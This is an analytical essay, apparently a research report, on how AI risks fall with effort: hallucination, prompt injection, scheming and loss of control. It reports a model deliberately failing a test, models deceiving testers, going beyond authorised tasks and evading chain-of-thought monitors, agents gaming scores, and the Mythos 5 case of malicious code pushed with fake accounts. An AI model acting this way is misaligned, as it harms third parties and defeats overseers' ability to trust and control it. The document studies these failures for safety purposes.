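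Removing permissions limits some uses of a model more than others. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger can't send messages from your account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. An assistant that only summarises mail would lose almost nothing under this rule. One that answers customers and issues refunds would need a person to approve each action, and if there are too many actions for anyone to check properly, the company may have to do without the agent.

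## Hallucination: proofs of inevitability and the option of not answering

The argument that prompt injection is inherent rests on how present models read text. For hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, theorists have offered mathematical proofs of inevitability. Two of these proofs use different definitions of hallucination, and their assumptions limit how much a developer can learn from them, as with the inevitability theorems for image classifiers.

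### A truth chosen to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) avoids having to define truth in the real world by working in a formal one, where a fixed function f gives every possible question exactly one correct answer. A language model is any program that always finishes and gives an output, and it learns f from questions paired with their correct answers. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it would answer at least one of the infinitely many questions differently from f.

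The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists the models in some family, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers all the questions. It then sets the correct answer to question 1 to something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, then model 5, for example, gets question 5 and every later question wrong. The argument works for any architecture and any amount of training data.

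Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after the models are fixed, much as an adaptive attacker designs an attack after studying the defence. They therefore prove that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers it fails to learn, which leaves open how badly it does on the questions people ask. One of their concrete examples is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. All existing models run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time grows fairly slowly with the length of the input, so none can do this once n is large. At n = 40 the list has over a trillion entries, and few users would need it.

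Xu and colleagues also point out that their general theorem doesn't cover a model that can consult a database or a search engine, because it gets information about f from outside its training examples. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if a model answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer wrong.

### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

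In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this result and strengthen it by proving that a single set of correct answers can make every possible model wrong on infinitely many questions. They object that infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, yet users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

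They prove that a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long users' inputs are. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

The proof assumes nothing about how the truth is structured, so learning the answer to one question need not help with any other. "Enough" training data would therefore presumably have to cover nearly everything users ask. That is little help to a developer who wants to know what it would take to halve today's error rate.

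### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a quantitative result about arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. They define a hallucination as a false statement of this kind. They assume ideal training data: independently sampled documents with no errors and at most one such fact each. They also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement look more likely to be true than another, and that the model writes without a prompt.

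They also assume the model is calibrated. Roughly, this means that the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in natural text. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration.

The proof starts from the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the sample is close to the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, then about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text will not be in the training data. About 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model writes must therefore also be unseen. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model can't distinguish true unseen birthdays from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous.

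With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a billion documents and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms add up to only about 0.05 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated algorithm that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once, so nobody can raise this lower bound much in general.

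The bound varies with the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half the lunches it describes. Article titles usually appear in many places, so the theorem gives almost no reason for a model to invent references, though models have been notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited model capacity, which better engineering might remove.

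The definition of a fact is also unusual. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, notes that a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their title that hallucination is inevitable. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate falls as miscalibration rises, and developers already use later stages of training that reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated.

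### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". (*Nature* published a version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).) They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage of training. Their counterexample is a program that would make a poor chatbot but never hallucinates, because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

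Models can also avoid some errors without declining more questions. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the way developers score their models. Most tests give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a mark, while one that declines to answer has none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Letting the model search the web reduces hallucination, but when the search fails, the scoring still rewards guessing.

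"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks, and not answering earns zero. A model with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) marks on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine marks.

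### Errors avoided and answers lost on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*).

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
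|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

For every 100 questions, the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 51 more than o4-mini and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones. It therefore avoided 0.96 wrong answers per extra question declined and 24.5 per right answer lost. OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the second ratio could be from about 16 to 50. If o4-mini had declined questions at random, it would have avoided only about three wrong answers for each right answer lost.

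On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini. Deducting even a twentieth of a mark for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. If graders deducted a full mark, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, while a program that declined every question would score zero, higher than both.

The size of the improvement depends on whether it is measured over all questions or only those the model answered. Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds as a share of all questions, but more than half of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong. The second figure matters more to someone who acts on every answer.

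The ratio of 24.5 also isn't the slope of a risk-reduction curve, because the two models differ in their training, and perhaps in the facts they learned, as well as in their willingness to answer. If GPT-5-thinking-mini would have got 30% right by attempting every question, then declining lost it 8 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 44 errors, a ratio of 5.5.

### How one model's curve could look

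Testers could plot a real curve by giving one model the same questions at several confidence thresholds. In an invented example, the model's confidence is accurate, so it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Its confidence is also spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A model with accurate confidence can still decline to answer, unlike one that must match the statistics of its training text.

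| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors avoided per right answer lost, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.2 |

A model's first abstentions lose few right answers because it would have got most of those questions wrong. At a threshold t, the next question it declines had a probability t of being answered correctly, so the model avoids (1 − t)/t errors for each right answer lost. That is one error per right answer at 50%, and one-ninth of an error at 90%. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers is the inverse of this ratio, t/(1 − t), so choosing a penalty means choosing how many right answers to give up to avoid one error.

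### A benchmark that deducts marks

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that deducts one mark for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and there is no penalty for declining a question.

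When the benchmark launched in November 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), with 54. The scores aren't directly comparable, but an easier test can't explain the rise, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

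Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 46, so it gets 22% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 10%. For Carbon, the company gives a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which means wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right. With a net score of 54, this implies that Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon gives roughly two fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 for each right answer it loses.

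Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't get more than about 49% right. Compared with Carbon, it loses at least three right answers for each error it avoids. These are separate models again, so the figures don't trace a curve, although the number of right answers lost per error avoided rises much as in the invented example. In a June 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably achieved it by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer.

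Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for managing such trade-offs. Deducting marks for wrong answers is a simple framework for this trade-off, but the right deduction depends on the use. A quiz app might deduct one mark, while a service that advises on drug doses might need to deduct nine or more.

### A non-zero floor and a measured level

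Xu and colleagues' theorem can't explain why o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini 26%, because it applies equally to both when they answer without outside help. It rules out only a model that would answer every possible question correctly whatever the truth turned out to be. It doesn't give the minimum error rate or how error rates vary above that minimum.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate, but only for a calibrated model writing about arbitrary facts. For each percentage point a model's hallucination rate falls below the bound, the model must be miscalibrated by at least a point. But calibration here means matching the statistics of the training text, which users have little reason to want, so a developer can't tell from the required miscalibration what users would lose. Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs that, for broad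 classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. How much of that range a useful model would have to give up is again an empirical question.

As with other losses of capability, the floor is zero if the model can give up as many answers as necessary. A buyer needs to know how many answers would be left at an acceptable error rate. If a hospital wanted the model in the invented example to give wrong answers to no more than 1% of its questions, it would have to set the threshold at about 86%, and the model would then answer about one question in seven.

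## Deceptive and misaligned behaviour: what training has removed and at what cost

Deception is harder to measure than the invention of facts, which usually happens whether or not anyone is checking. A model that can deceive people may also behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including staying within the limits they set. Many of them worry most about scheming, in which a misaligned model secretly pursues its own goals and people might eventually lose control of it.

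### Training against covert action

The best-known attempt to train this behaviour away comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used a broad category, covert actions, as a stand-in for scheming. A model acts covertly if it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. In one environment, a model about to take a chemistry test learns from a document that the developer won't release a model that scores too well. OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers in this situation.

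The researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbid covert action and require the model to raise conflicts with a person instead. They used deliberative alignment to train o3 and the smaller o4-mini to reason about these principles. They then tested the trained models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, designed to be very different from the training material.

The average rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Each is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, or about five halvings. The training also worked on models that already had a misaligned goal, although it never eliminated covert action. The study reports rates but not spending, so it gives two risk levels on each model's risk-reduction curve but not how much was spent to get from one to the other.

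### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues often found remarks about being tested for alignment in the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Strengthening the models' belief that they were being tested made covert actions rarer, and weakening it made them more common, so the researchers could not exclude evaluation awareness as a partial cause of the fall in covert actions after training.

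They did not work out how much of the fall came from awareness of being tested and how much from a real change in behaviour, but arithmetic limits how much awareness can explain. Suppose the trained o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test. All its covert actions then happen in the tests it fails to recognise, and its rate in those tests is 0.4% divided by their share of all tests.

| Share of tests the trained o3 recognises | Highest possible rate in the other tests |
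|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

Awareness of being tested could therefore explain the whole fall in covert action only if o3 recognised at least about 97% of the tests. If it recognised half, training still reduced covert action at least sixteenfold in the other half.

This calculation assumes that o3 behaves in real work as it does in tests it fails to recognise, which may be wrong. The most convincing tests might also be the ones that give a model the least incentive to misbehave. Researchers can't simply count the tests a model recognises, because it may not write down that it suspects a test. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade the programs that monitor their chains of thought, though largely in tests that instructed them to do so. The training clearly lowered the rate in tests and probably changed behaviour in ordinary use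 too, but nobody knows whether the reduction there is threefold or thirtyfold.

OpenAI later revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to make this limitation more explicit. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This matters because tests that existed earlier could have influenced the training.

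### An automated research team

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closest to measuring a return on alignment effort, because they gave every attempt the same budget. They built a team of AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that tries to train one bad habit at a time out of a small open-weight model. The ten habits were:

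- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- complying with jailbreaks
- following injected instructions
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Four agents surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks without showing the agents the test questions. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

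The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes, so a model that improves from 60% to 90% scores 75%. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a combined score of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If the model makes no progress on one benchmark, the combined score is zero.

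For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the Petri audits, in which one AI invents a tempting conversation for the model and another judges its replies. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

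For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea in all seven cases. For deception, Anthropic reports that the best automated method closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea 20%, while an appendix to the paper gives 82% for the automated method.

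Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the automated score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Still, the agents didn't seem to need human direction, since thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had also reported earlier, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

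### What a halving cost

Chen and colleagues don't calculate a return per dollar, but their figures allow a rough estimate for deception. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes about 75 hours of chip time. Closing 82% of the gap leaves 18%, which is equivalent to halving it about two and a half times. Each halving therefore cost at most about $390 for the agents and took around 30 hours of chip time for training.

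People were much more expensive. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200 before anyone tried it. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, at a cost of about $130.

These figures are averages over a whole run, and further progress at the end of the run may have cost more. They exclude the salaries of the people who built the system and checked the benchmarks, and the target for deception was a model with only 2 billion parameters. The cost of a halving also varies between failures. In two re-runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap, which is at most half a halving. If those runs used the full budget, halving sycophancy cost at least five times as much as halving deception. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

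Chen and colleagues also caught 39 attempts by the agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its failure.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a more serious problem. They argue that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned model. Measured misalignment would fall without a fall in actual misalignment, much as the image classifiers' defences seemed to work until better attacks defeated them.

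Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can already detect. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because it replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized". They also expect progress to slow for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took two days instead of half an hour, 150 trials would need 7,200 hours of chip time instead of 75.

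In a first test on a frontier model, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% for alignment on Petri, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the seven-point gap doesn't measure what the rest of Anthropic's work contributed, because Sonnet 5 had optimised for Petri directly and the early version had already received some alignment training. The researchers took the useful precaution of rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested.

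### The alignment tax

Researchers often use "alignment tax" to mean the safety tax, the loss of capability caused by alignment training. Chen and colleagues measured it with MMLU (college-level knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following explicit instructions about the answer). They disqualified a method only if the trained model scored lower than the original on at least one of these tests and the two scores' margins of error did not overlap.

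The models largely kept their knowledge, with MMLU scores level or higher for eight of the ten reported methods. GSM8K scores were level or higher for seven, although the method against reward hacking lost 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points for those targeting five of the failures, including deception.

None of these losses disqualified a method, because with 200 to 300 questions per test, only losses above roughly 11 to 13 points could be detected reliably. But all ten results fell, which is harder to dismiss. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. Several failures shared a target model, however, so the results are not fully independent. Each halving of deception lowered instruction-following by four to five points, which a user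 would probably notice.

Other studies suggest that the tax depends heavily on the method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that safety training restored the refusals of reasoning models but made them worse at reasoning. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan and colleagues trained a small model to give a user who presses a false belief the same answer it would give to a neutral question. According to one of the human proposals that Chen and colleagues reprint, the model then avoided sycophancy about 62% of the time, up from 48.9%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. Training on answers that the model had not produced itself did make it less capable.

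Training can also worsen another safety problem, or even the one it was meant to fix. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can entrench a model's existing misaligned tendencies. The same proposal describes an older case in which researchers applied preference optimisation, a common training method, to a model with 8 billion parameters, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

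### Failures in stronger models

In September 2026, a year after the anti-scheming study, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone.

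Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains the one that seems to have mattered here. OpenAI had reduced what it calls model laziness, where a model stops before finishing the job. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits that somebody set deliberately. Keeping an agent within its authority may therefore leave more work unfinished, much as CaMeL's protection against prompt injection does. OpenAI also lost time by giving up the launch.

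In OpenAI's alignment tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Both findings can be true because an average over many kinds of violation can fall while one serious kind becomes more common.

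### The Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already seen such an attack on a real target. In July 2026 it discovered that agents in its cyber tests had acted against people and organisations outside the tests. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

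Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

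Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to argue that its targets were simulated, but never to argue that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

In the anti-scheming study, models behaved better when they thought they were in a test, so test results could make them look too safe. In this incident, Mythos 5 used the same belief to justify an attack. Because it concluded that nothing was real even when real people were involved, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model mentions the simulation.

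The measured rate of this behaviour depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Those replays started at a chosen point in the original transcript, after the model had already got into the situation. Of AISI's 122 original runs, which used several models, about 8% contained any unsanctioned action. When Anthropic searched its own evaluation records, including a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts, it found only the four serious incidents it already knew about. All four happened because a misconfigured test was connected to the open internet, so few of the other runs can have offered the same opportunity.

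None of these figures measures the risk to an ordinary user. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for AISI's test, and it maintains that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The 83% measures the model's inclination at one moment, without the rest of the system.

### One curve or a new one for each model

In 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in OpenAI's tests than the model before it, and Mythos 5 showed more motivated reasoning than weaker models from the same company, although scores on some safety tests do rise with general capability. These results suggest that effort doesn't move a developer along a single curve, with each model starting at the level of risk its predecessor had reached.

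The risk does not always grow with each release. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, the newer models may be just as likely as Mythos 5 to misbehave when they don't think they are being tested.

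Most plausibly, each model starts a new curve, but developers bring along the methods they worked out on the old one. Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on larger models, so developers may be able to skip much of the search for a method. They must still repeat the training itself, and later training could undo it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which rewards a model for getting results and is a large part of how companies now make agents more capable.

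The consequences depend more on the cost of each halving than on the starting rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tests, the developer wants about 0.3%, and each halving costs $1 million. Five halvings cost $5 million. If the next model starts at 20%, the developer needs one more halving and pays $6 million, a manageable increase. But if the cost of each halving also doubles with every generation, the developer pays $12 million for the second model and $28 million for the third, which starts at 40%.

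To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to publish the rate before and after alignment training for successive models, on the same tests, along with what the training cost. The anti-scheming study reported before-and-after rates for o3 and o4-mini. The same kind of training halved the rate about five times in both models, from different starting points. But both models belong to one generation, so comparing them can't show whether the next five halvings would cost more.

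## Loss of control: a risk curve fitted to expert judgment

A permanent loss of human control, the outcome that many researchers fear most from misaligned AI, has never happened and could happen only once. Developers can't test for it repeatedly, as they can for deception in each new model, so any curve for this risk has to start from people's judgment.

### A ceiling of about 1% a month

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on deliberately slowing AI development. A week later, a group of forecasters proposed four ways the government could slow its own companies in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Three of them restrict how companies use computing power or AI models. The government could order a temporary pause, reserve minimum shares of computing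 power for customers and for published safety research, or bar models less than nine months old from helping with AI research.

Under the fourth option, the government would directly cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, say, 1% a month. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate that risk for the coming period.

The forecasters illustrate the cap with numbers given "for the sake of example". The numbers cover the period from an Automated Coder, which fully automates software engineering, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the assessors at work, the risk falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. That averages roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies.

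The calculation holds only if the period stays at 18 months. Three companies then run for 54 company-months, and at an average risk of 1% per company-month, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. But the AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the companies used that year to extend the period to 30 months, the same average would give a total risk of about 60%.

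The forecasters call the threshold "enormously high" and note that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each imposed a 1% risk a month, the total would be about 30% a year, some 3,000 times HSE's upper limit on the annual risk of death for a member of the public. The forecasters defend the threshold by arguing that keeping the risk down to even 1% might be extremely difficult while AI is improving so fast.

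They also acknowledge that companies would press the assessors to find little risk, and that nobody could prove a particular judgment was biased. The evaluation group METR already assesses several companies, but its assessment contains no numerical risk estimates, so the assessors would first have to develop some kind of probabilistic risk assessment.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

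In the working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a risk-reduction curve from the AI Futures Project's example numbers. He wanted to know whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay without knowing how well safety research works. He presents his figures as consequences of the example, not as estimates.

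The model uses hazard rates. A monthly hazard of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe in that month, if none has happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added over time. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and a 40% risk to 0.511.

Gan divides the hazard into two parts, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so delay reduces the total only if people learn something useful in the meantime.

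What they learn is safety knowledge, S, which reduces both parts in the same proportion:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, running from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the final milestone, and speed is how fast F is rising. h(F) is the state hazard, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, whatever its level. The hazard follows the simple curve from the first section, with a floor of zero and with knowledge instead of spending on the horizontal axis.

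A laboratory builds S by putting computing power into safety research. In the full-speed scenario, it uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Gan defines the yield as the knowledge gained each month at the usual 5% safety share. He assumes half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Moving all compute into safety therefore multiplies the share by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74.

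He also assumes that danger rises steeply with capability. Three-quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which the laboratory crosses in the last three months. The monthly hazard climbs from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. At that final rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70%.

### Deriving a yield from the fall to 40%

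The AI Futures Project gave no figure for the yield, so Gan inferred one. He treated the system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. During the pause, the laboratory keeps using 5% of its compute for safety, and its total compute stops growing. The laboratory then follows the full-speed path with an extra year of safety knowledge.

For the risk to fall from 75% to 40%, the cumulative hazard must fall from 1.386 to 0.511, or by a factor of 2.71. If the pause itself were harmless, the year would have to add ln 2.71, or almost exactly 1, to S. That is 0.083 a month. But the Automated Coder keeps running during the pause, with a small state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the yield σ must be slightly higher. It solves

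0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause, which shrinks as knowledge accumulates. The second is the hazard of the later path, reduced by what is learned during the year. Solving for σ gives 0.0861. At that value, the pause contributes 0.018 and the later path contributes 0.493.

A month of safety research at the usual share of compute therefore cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Halving it takes about 8 months at that share, or 2.9 months with all compute on safety.

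### A 57-fold cut in 30 months

Gan sets the ceiling at a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. He chose this level because a laboratory that met it by slowing down would be delayed by exactly a year at the fitted yield. The regulator also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, which gives the laboratory 30 months in total.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard 5.8 times. At 2.9 months per halving, this takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the fit implies, it would take more than 30 months, and no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

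This test is lenient because it lets the laboratory spend all its compute on safety for 30 months, even though it also has to develop the final model in that time. Failing the test rules out a workable plan under the risk model's assumptions, but passing it isn't enough to show that one exists.

The 57-fold cut also depends partly on the fit. At full speed, the final model has a state hazard of 0.60 a month after 18 months of safety research. Gan multiplies this by 4.7 to remove the effect of that research, which gives 2.82 a month. A higher yield would therefore make the research look more effective and the unprotected model look more dangerous. Lowering the ceiling from 1.6% to 1% per company changes the requirements to a 94-fold cut, at least 19.3 months, and 0.64 times the fitted productivity.

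### Learning first, and what customers would lose

In Gan's workable plan, learn-then-replay, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety for a year and doesn't improve its models. It then repeats the full-speed path a year late. Its compute doubles every six months, so by then it has four times as much and can match the original pace of research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

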